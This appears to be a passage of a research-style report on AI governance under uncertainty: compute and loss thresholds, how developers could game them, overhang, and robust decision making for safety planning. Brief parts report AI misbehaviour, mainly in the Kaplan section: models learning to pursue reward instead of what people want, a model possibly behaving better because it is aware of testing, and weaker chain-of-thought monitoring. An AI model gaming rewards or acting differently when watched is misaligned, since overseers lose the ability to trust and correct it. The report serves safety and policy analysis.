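| Three large advances, one after another | 5% | 23% | 65% |

The two lower rows support a wait of more than ten years, but anyone who relies on them has to defend the extra premise.

Forecasts of AGI can mislead whether they treat the missing abilities separately or as a single event. Suppose five abilities are missing, and each has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years. The chance of having all five by then is only 8% if they are independent, but 60% if one advance would provide them all. Both the transformer and reasoning training improved many abilities at once, so assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. But someone who forecasts AGI as a single event may forget an ability that turns out to be essential.

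Mathematics is a recent test of the argument. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but that gap closed within about a year. Other gaps may be harder to close. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's weakness at messy, real-world work compared with clean test tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. A method that lets AI do months of messy work would probably take much longer to test than a proof takes to check, as would a new pretraining method. Slow testing is a better reason to expect delay than the fact that the method is still unknown.

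## Limits on compute or loss, and how new methods weaken them

Several governments decide which AI models to regulate partly by how much compute went into training them. These rules weaken as methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on loss instead, which would account for better training methods but would also have problems.

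### How fast a compute threshold erodes

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its most demanding duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

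If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the law was written takes 10^25/g^t FLOP after t years. The table shows this figure after three years for yearly gains of 1.6 (from small experiments), 3 (from statistical models) and 10 (Anson Ho's guess). It assumes that one H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Yearly factor g | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 30-day run | Time on 128 H100s |
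|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10^25 | 9,600 | 6 years |
| 1.6 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2,400 | 18 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 360 | 12 weeks |
| 10 | 10^22 | 10 | 2 days |

The last column matters for international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check that nobody is secretly doing a large training run. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre, and operators would account for how the chips were used. One promising option is to restrict the data that can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. A group could still run a finished model and send out its answers, but the groups couldn't exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train one model together.

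Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, then after three years a single isolated group could do the whole run in two days, and the restriction would no longer prevent it. The bottom row assumes that a thousandfold reduction in compute is possible for models small enough to train on a few chips, which is uncertain.

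### Wider access and higher performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling compute requirements. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that each developer gets more capability from its own budget.

Suppose a large developer trains with 10^25 FLOP and a small one with 10^23, and both use the same methods. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, the small developer reaches the large one's original level after two years. By then the large developer has 10^27 FLOP of effective compute without buying more chips, so it is still a hundredfold ahead. If the gains grow with scale as strongly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, a hundredfold lead in physical compute becomes a 600-fold lead in effective compute.

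The largest developers will therefore usually reach a new capability first, and smaller ones will follow. Pilz, Heim and Brown want governments to use the time in between to prepare defences. How much time they have depends on how quickly smaller developers catch up.

### Which rate a rule should assume

A rule meant to cover everyone who could build a model with a particular dangerous capability should lower its threshold over time to match the catch-up rate. That rate should include the help that followers get from distillation, because the capability is as dangerous in a distilled model as in the original. The AI Act partly accounts for distillation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute, but doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher model.

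A compute threshold meant to cover only the most advanced developers should rise with the largest training runs. If those runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold should rise 64-fold in three years. A threshold tied to a fixed capability should fall as the compute needed to reach that capability falls. Over the same three years, it should fall 27-fold if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or 1,000-fold if it falls tenfold a year. If both thresholds started at the same number, they would then be about 1,700 to 64,000 times apart, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

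The AI Act is closer to a frontier rule, because it defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Act's definition gives their position some support.

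However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes its training is more efficient.

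If regulators had set a threshold of 10^25 in 2023 and raised it fourfold a year, it would have reached 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026, exempting most of that year's Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the disclosed figures include post-training and worries that clusters too small to be monitored may soon be able to train dangerous models. A commenter points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more than 10^26.

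Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further than McCandlish. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but a threshold for single runs would miss much of it.

### The law on updating thresholds

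The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements as one possible reason. The Commission can also designate an individual model as a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. The criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

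The threshold has not changed so far. In 2025, experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to contest the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July keeps the threshold at 10^25. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

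California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

A single reduction in the threshold wouldn't stay effective for long. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about five years of progress at 1.6 times a year, two years at 3 times a year and one year at 10 times a year. Yearly reviews can keep the threshold up to date at the slower rates if someone acts on their recommendations.

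### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of loss, measured by log-perplexity, that none of them will pass until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Other measurements would supplement the loss. Developers would have to reach a concrete milestone before each limit was lifted, and further limits would follow. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an overseer reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the main passage of the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

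Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the pace measured since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At its average pace since 2022, it would reach 0.70 in roughly eight months and 0.68 in roughly a year.

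The scaling law shows what a loss limit adds:

L = E + A·(k·C)^(−a)

A compute limit fixes the physical compute C and lets the loss fall as the efficiency k rises. A loss limit L* instead fixes the product k·C, so the most compute a developer may use is

C = (1/k)·(A/(L* − E))^(1/a)

If better methods triple k, a limit on loss automatically cuts the permitted compute to a third, so regulators don't have to estimate the disputed rate of progress. The limit would also cover methods with a different exponent or floor, because developers would measure the loss directly instead of calculating it from this formula. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason, though not necessarily the right measure for pacing.

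Pachocki names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss for the AI Futures Project:

- **Comparison between companies.** Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models both need 600 bits to store a passage of 1,000 characters. If one company's tokenizer makes 250 tokens of it and the other's makes 350, their losses are 2.4 and 1.7 bits per token. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.6 for both. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide a shared test dataset.
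- **Distance from practical tests.** A loss of 0.70 doesn't tell anyone whether a model can break into a computer network, or which safeguard it needs.
- **Progress outside pretraining.** A loss limit would leave developers free to scale up reinforcement learning.
- **The unknown floor.** Nobody knows how low loss can go, so it is hard to judge how large a step from 0.70 to 0.68 is or how many more limits will be needed.

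Larsen and colleagues don't find the second and fourth difficulties very worrying, because these mainly affect when to apply a limit. They think developers should slow down now, since neither alignment nor security is adequate.

### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan supports shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The details are in 机器之心.

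**Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

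**A developer can make its model's loss look worse with almost no harm to its business.** It could change how it reduces the learning rate at the end of training, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, however, the developer would have to weaken the product or lie about it.

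**A limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning.** They could apply much more of it to smaller base models, or even move text prediction into the stage after pretraining. If the limit were on loss, developers could use the compute freed by each efficiency gain for reinforcement learning, since they could no longer use it to lower the loss.

Kaplan believes this route is riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing what people want. As evidence, he cites misalignment scores, where lower is better, from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

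This evidence is weak, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. Other explanations are possible too, because the evidence covers only four models from one company. By contrast, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes chain-of-thought monitoring less useful. Kaplan replies that better base models also make better monitors.

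His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds several measures:

- the finished model's score on a capability index such as the ECI
- tests of whether it can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee

Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to allow this. Developers would also wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on AI-led research, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. None of this is a limit yet, because there is no agreed level at which developers must stop.

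### Gaming the limit

A developer could easily game a loss limit, as Larsen and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test text.

A subtler trick would be to move 5% of every real token's probability to a token that never appears. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, and hide roughly four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace. An auditor could undo it with a small correction.

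Gaming is harder to identify when a company has good reasons to use a training method that could change the ordinary loss, such as predicting several tokens at once or filling in missing words. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to reveal any hidden ability. They expect auditors to notice blatant gaming and think the standard could improve over time, but it may often be unclear what counts as gaming.

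### Overhang

An overhang is progress that developers have made but not used. Under a loss limit, developers still have reasons to look for better training methods. Judging by Barnett's study of past innovations, they could develop many of these methods with little compute.

Suppose a limit lasts from January to December, while methods become three times as efficient and the available compute quadruples. When the limit ends, the developer can start a training run with 12 times as much effective compute as before. If that run finishes the following April, the developer is back on its old trend. A capability due at the start of the limit arrives 15 months late, but one due after that April arrives on time, and more than a year's progress comes in a single step. Others could benefit sooner if the unused methods leaked or were stolen.

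Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, with an illustrative drop from 66% to 20%, but the company could later move the compute back. Pachocki's proposal creates less overhang than a limit on all capabilities would, because post-training could continue. But Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still more capable systems despite the limit.

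Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they think other pacing proposals are better and would like this one much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents, and that developers might lift the limit gradually or never. This argument depends on people using the extra time well. If safety research made no progress during the year in the example above, the limit would mainly make the jump more sudden.

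### If a wholly new method appears

A new method could predict text far more efficiently than today's models, or it could work without predicting text at all. Byrnes, for example, expects a successor that would not learn its abilities from human-written text. The table compares how well four kinds of limit would work against such methods.

| Limit on | Text predictor that needs a thousandth of the compute | Capable system that does not predict text | When a violation can be known |
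|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fails | Fails if training is cheap | Before training |
| Pretraining loss | Works | May be impossible to apply | During pretraining |
| Tested capability | Works | Works if the tests cover its abilities | After training |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | May delay discovery, but doesn't limit the result | Same | While research continues |

New methods weaken limits on tested capability the least, because evaluators can give the same tasks to any system that can attempt them. But evaluators learn the result only after the system exists, when someone could already steal it or use it for research. They may also have no test for an ability that nobody expected.

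With familiar methods, developers can reduce this delay by using scaling laws fitted to small runs to predict the result of a large one. They would have no scaling law for a new method, so its first large run could go from well short of a limit to far past it. Compute limits apply before training and don't require inspectors to understand the method, but they are useful only against methods that need a lot of compute.

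The AI Act lets the Commission designate individual models, which could cover a new system trained with less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But the Commission would first have to learn that the system exists, and a developer that stays well below the threshold may have little reason to disclose what it has built.

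## Choosing plans that hold up when the methods are unknown

Governments, companies and research funders have to plan for AI before anyone knows how fast methods will improve or which method will come next. This is deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision can't agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency run from 1.6-fold to well over 10-fold, and nobody can list the methods that might replace today's.

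The usual way to choose a plan requires one agreed set of probabilities. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, gives the rule. With U(a, s) for the value of plan a in future s, and p(s) for the probability of that future, the planner picks the plan with the largest expected value:

expected value of plan a = Σ U(a, s)·p(s)

A forecaster can assign a probability to each scenario, but people who disagree about AI will choose different probabilities. They then argue about the forecast instead of what to do. Opponents can block a plan by casting doubt on the prediction behind it, even if the plan would also make sense under other predictions.

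*The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence et al., 2024) describes a family of methods for making decisions when there are substantial limits on what anyone can know. Planners who use these methods start with the plans, look for futures in which each one does badly, and only then ask how likely those futures are. This way, people can sometimes agree on a plan while still disagreeing about the future.

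### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed one of these methods, robust decision making. It grew out of a dispute at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the coming war. The supporters declined, saying the models provided insight, not predictions. In robust decision making, analysts use models to learn how a plan could fail, so they don't need the models to predict what will happen.

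The method has four steps, which analysts repeat as often as they need to:

1. **List the plans**, along with the goals, the uncertain quantities and a model that connects them.
2. **Generate many futures.** A computer runs every plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain quantities.
3. **Find where each plan fails.** Analysts search the results for the few conditions that best separate failures from successes.
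4. **Revise the plans** to cope better with those conditions, compare what each revision gains and loses, and run the model again.

Lempert and a colleague used an early version to compare a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They generated 1,611 futures that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise, the tax and subsidy together did best. They then used a computer to search for plausible futures that contradicted this conclusion and found none.

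A similar study of AI safety funding could vary the yearly efficiency gain, the date a new method arrives, the months of warning beforehand, and the share of existing safety work that would still apply to it. Suppose a plan to study only language models failed mainly when a new method arrived within three years and less than a fifth of the work carried over. Planners would then know to investigate the arrival date and the share of work that carries over. They could also add a team to make more of the work carry over.

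### A regret table

A planner can do a simple version on paper with three plans and three futures. The scores below are invented and show, from 0 to 100, how much each plan would reduce the risks of AI. The number in brackets is the plan's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best score any listed plan gets in that future.

| Plan | Trend continues | New method speeds progress | Progress stalls | Worst regret |
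|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for present methods only | 90 (0) | 10 (50) | 60 (10) | 50 |
| Prepare for any method | 40 (50) | 60 (0) | 70 (0) | 50 |
| Split the effort | 75 (15) | 45 (15) | 65 (5) | 15 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule, under which a planner chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. Here that means splitting the effort.

Suppose a forecaster gives the three futures probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. Preparing only for present methods then has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 76, compared with 70 for splitting the effort and 48 for preparing for any method. This forecaster should therefore prepare only for present methods.

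To find where the two rules agree, let n be the chance of a new method and s the chance of a stall. The chance that the trend continues is then 1 − n − s. Comparing the expected values shows that splitting the effort beats preparing only for present methods when

10n + 4s > 3

and beats preparing for any method when

10n + 8s < 7

If the chance of a stall is 20%, splitting the effort has the highest expected value whenever the chance of a new method is between 22% and 54%. Two people who put the chance of a new method at 25% and 50% can therefore agree to split the effort without settling their disagreement.

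Someone who sees a 10% chance that a new advance will make existing safety work obsolete should still reject the split, unless they doubt that estimate. They have good reason to doubt it, because counting past advances gave a chance of anywhere from 10% to 95% that another large one will arrive within five years, and only some large advances would make the work obsolete.

Analysts who use robust decision making often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some tolerance, instead of looking only at the worst case. With a tolerance of 15 points, splitting the effort passes in all three futures, and each other plan passes in two. With a tolerance of 10, splitting passes in only one. Splitting is never the best plan in hindsight, so it appeals only to people who can accept a moderate loss in every future.

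### Adaptive plans

Planners can also change course as they learn. An adaptive plan consists of actions to take now, signposts to watch, and triggers, which are the signpost readings at which planners switch to a response they chose in advance. In the climate study, the subsidy ended permanently if the technology's market share rose above one level or failed to reach a lower level within a set number of years.

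To choose signposts, planners can list the assumptions that must hold for the plan to work. RAND developed this approach, assumption-based planning, to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. For each assumption that might prove false, planners look for ways to make that less likely, a fallback in case it happens, and a signpost that would reveal it.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is unusually explicit about its assumptions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that leading AI systems will keep coming from the current paradigm, which they define broadly as learning and search with growing compute and data and increasingly efficient algorithms. They say this assumption would be wrong if progress stopped before AI became capable of severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaced the current one. They also assume that capabilities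 won't jump suddenly if compute and research effort grow gradually.

Some of their decisions depend on these assumptions. For instance, Shah and colleagues postpone work on the risk that an AI's goals will drift as it learns during use, because today's models learn too little that way. To check whether this assumption still holds, they suggest tracking how good models become at learning new skills without further training.

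Mowshowitz objects in *On Google's safety plan* that DeepMind also needs a plan for a sudden jump in one of its own experiments. This plan can't be as detailed as the others, but the company should at least decide beforehand who can raise the alarm, who must, and what happens next, because there will be little time and strong pressure to do nothing.

The value of an adaptive plan depends on how early its signposts give warning. Suppose a fourth plan starts with present methods, keeps a small team working on alternatives, and expands that team if a signpost reaches its trigger. It scores 85 if the trend continues and 65 if progress stalls. If a new method arrives, it scores 50 with early warning and 20 with late warning. Splitting the effort from the start has a worst regret of 15, so the adaptive plan is better if the warning is early, when its worst regret is 10, and worse if the warning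 is late, when its worst regret is 40.

### Signposts for a new method

The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Signpost | Sign of a new method | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or test scores in small training runs | A steeper curve or a lower floor | Days or weeks for the developer; outsiders may never find out |
| Training compute of leading models | One developer needs far less than its rivals | Months, if the developer discloses it |
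| Learning during use | A model acquires and keeps new skills without retraining | Weeks after release, if evaluators have a good test |
| METR's time horizon or the ECI | Several models in a row score far above the trend | Weeks for one model, perhaps a year for a trend |
| Jobs and productivity | Large effects across the economy | Years |

Outsiders can't see the earliest signposts. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on LessWrong, notes that if everyone involved has reasons for secrecy, a signpost may give no warning until it is time to act. Planners would then have to pay for preparations in advance, most of which would turn out to be unnecessary. Small training runs also miss methods that work only at scale.

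Early signposts also tend to give more false alarms. Suppose an alarm goes off in 80% of the futures with a new method and in 10% of the others. After one alarm, the forecaster who began with a 10% chance of a new method would raise it to 0.08/0.17, or 47%. At that chance, splitting the effort has the highest expected value in the regret table. A second, independent alarm would raise the chance to 88% and favor preparing for any method. A single alarm thus justifies a partial change of plan, and waiting for certainty would be a mistake.

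One alarm of this quality would raise the expected score from 76 to about 78, provided the forecaster gets it in time and loses nothing by switching plans. Perfect knowledge of the future would raise it to 83.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends concrete triggers. For example, if AI automates more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off. But the report warns against trip wires that automatically set off a policy. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached other remarkable milestones without any dramatic policy change. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A sensible compromise is a trigger that forces a review by a fixed date but leaves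 the decision open.

Badly chosen triggers also cause problems. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding, monitoring also tends to become occasional check-ins that provide no early warning.

### Spreading safety research across methods

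How much safety work would still be useful after a change of method depends on what the work relies on. This table gives a rough judgement for a switch to AI that learns mainly by trial and error instead of from text.

| Work | What it relies on | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's chain of thought | The model reasons in written words | Mostly useless |
| Tools for finding concepts inside a transformer | The transformer's internal structure | Researchers would have to rebuild most of them |
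| Training on written examples of good behavior | The model learns from text | Uncertain |
| Restricting and monitoring an AI's actions | The AI acts through computer systems that people control | Mostly still useful |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | The AI can attempt the tasks | Mostly still useful, but may miss new abilities |
| Skilled evaluators and emergency procedures | People and institutions | Still useful |

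Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about government policy. They recommend investing in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of trends, and forums for international coordination, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a fundamentally different paradigm. These investments remain useful because they don't depend on a particular architecture.

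The upper rows are still worthwhile. If present methods lead to very capable AI, knowing exactly how those systems work could be a great advantage. Shah and colleagues say it would be infeasible to design protections without a basic model of how developers will build AI.

Byrnes instead expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, which he describes in *My AGI safety research: 2025 review, '26 plans* as a form of reinforcement learning. He thinks that, for safety purposes, it has more in common with the agents that learned to play Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with today's language models.

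The programmers of such a system would have to write a reward function, the code that determines which outcomes the AI learns to want. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the wrong code would produce an AI that is callously indifferent to human welfare, and nobody knows what the right code is. Byrnes wants researchers to find workable ideas in the literature when they need them. He is exploring two approaches:

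- **Give the AI desires that people approve of** at some point in its training, and hope that they last. The danger is that they will change as the AI keeps learning and forms new concepts.
- **Base the reward function on human social instincts**, such as compassion. These may work only in beings that think at human speed and live in a society where nobody has overwhelming power.

Byrnes thinks both approaches have severe problems that may be impossible to solve. In 2026, he aims to make progress either on a solution, including draft code for reward functions and training environments, or on a proof that there isn't one.

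Work on brain-like AI would be far less useful if language models reached AGI first, but Byrnes's argument for it doesn't depend on everyone sharing his forecast. Since nobody knows what form AGI will take, he wants different researchers to prepare for different kinds of algorithm, and he thinks brain-like AI gets far too little attention compared with language models. Each researcher can then focus on one kind while the field as a whole covers several.

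Some plans fall in between. *My research agenda and work* describes safety planning for language models that developers have extended with continuous learning and better control over their own thinking. It presents these systems as the most likely route to AI that could take over, but acknowledges that something like Byrnes's system could get there first. This research would still draw on some of the advantages of language models, such as reasoning in words, while preparing for one of the abilities they now lack.

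### Applications to AI policy

AI policy has so far adopted the ideas behind robust decision making more than its computational methods. The post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* says its author had seen no computational modelling of this kind in AI governance. It proposes a shared model with tens of thousands of scenarios, which policy organisations could adapt to test their own plans.

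Mengesha draws on robust decision making to propose a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. An organisation that failed to act when its trigger was met could lose a bond. The leading AI companies already have triggers for stricter safeguards, but Mengesha finds that these are mostly internal and treat each type of hazard separately. The registry could show, for example, that two organisations' emergency plans each depend on the other acting first.

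Other proposals apply the same ideas without a formal model:

- *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) sets out a framework for ministries, courts and regulators that should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. It begins with a team that monitors capabilities.
- *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that governments be able to act early, expand their response if necessary and change it quickly as conditions change.
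- Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and on keeping its long-term options open, instead of trying to win a race to AGI.
- *Radical Optionality* also treats AI governance as a decision under extreme uncertainty. One of its authors, Bullock (2026), rejects both leaving AI largely unregulated and holding back frontier models until developers prove them safe.

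RAND also tests how people respond to AGI crises. Girven reports that it ran 52 two-hour exercises over a year, based on nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, a robot insurgency, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers. Such exercises can expose confusion about who decides what, which might not show up in a computer model. But nine scenarios cover far fewer combinations of conditions than a computer can test.

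### Objections and replies

**Regret depends on which plans are on the list.** Suppose we add a plan to bet everything on one particular new method, which scores 10, 100 and 20 in the three futures, where the 100 assumes that this method is the one that arrives. The best possible score in the middle column rises from 60 to 100, so the regret of splitting the effort there rises from 15 to 55. The worst regret of preparing for any method is still 50, which is now the smallest, so adding a plan that nobody chooses has changed the choice between the other plans.

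A planner can guard against this by checking the result with a rule that doesn't use regret. For instance, splitting the effort has the highest worst-case score, 45, with or without the extra plan. If the two rules favor different plans, the planner should ask whether the added plan is a real option.

The same objection applies to the list of futures. In a discussion of *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, the author accepts that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary, but replies that relevant ones can be selected by combining existing methods with judgement. It also helps to search by computer for futures in which a plan fails, though the search can vary only what is in the model. The model can include the effects of a method that nobody has thought of, such as a sudden fall in training costs, even though it can't include the method itself.

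**Using the minimax regret rule alone wastes information about probabilities.** The rule favors splitting the effort even if the chance of a new method is only 1%. With a 20% chance of a stall, splitting would give up about 10 points of expected value. Robust decision making doesn't require planners to ignore probabilities, though. They can find the probability at which the best plan changes, such as the 22% threshold above, and then judge whether the evidence points to a value above or below it. This is easier than agreeing on an exact probability, although in this case the evidence may not settle it.

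**Preparing for every scenario leaves less effort for each.** Sarma and colleagues warn that money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems, and that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. Spreading some effort across scenarios can still make sense for someone who cares only about expected value, because the first few researchers on a neglected problem often achieve more than the same number added to a crowded one.

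Suppose a funder has 100 researchers and thinks there is an 80% chance that present methods will lead to AGI and a 20% chance that a different method will. If the value of research grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers on the method that leads to AGI, the best division is 80 on present methods and 20 on the other. If it grows with the square root, so that returns diminish more slowly, the best division is 94 and 6. If returns don't diminish at all, all 100 should work on present methods.

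These formulas assume that even a very small team can be useful. Six people might be enough for theoretical work like Byrnes's, but they could achieve little on a method that needs large training runs. Spreading them across six methods would probably achieve even less.
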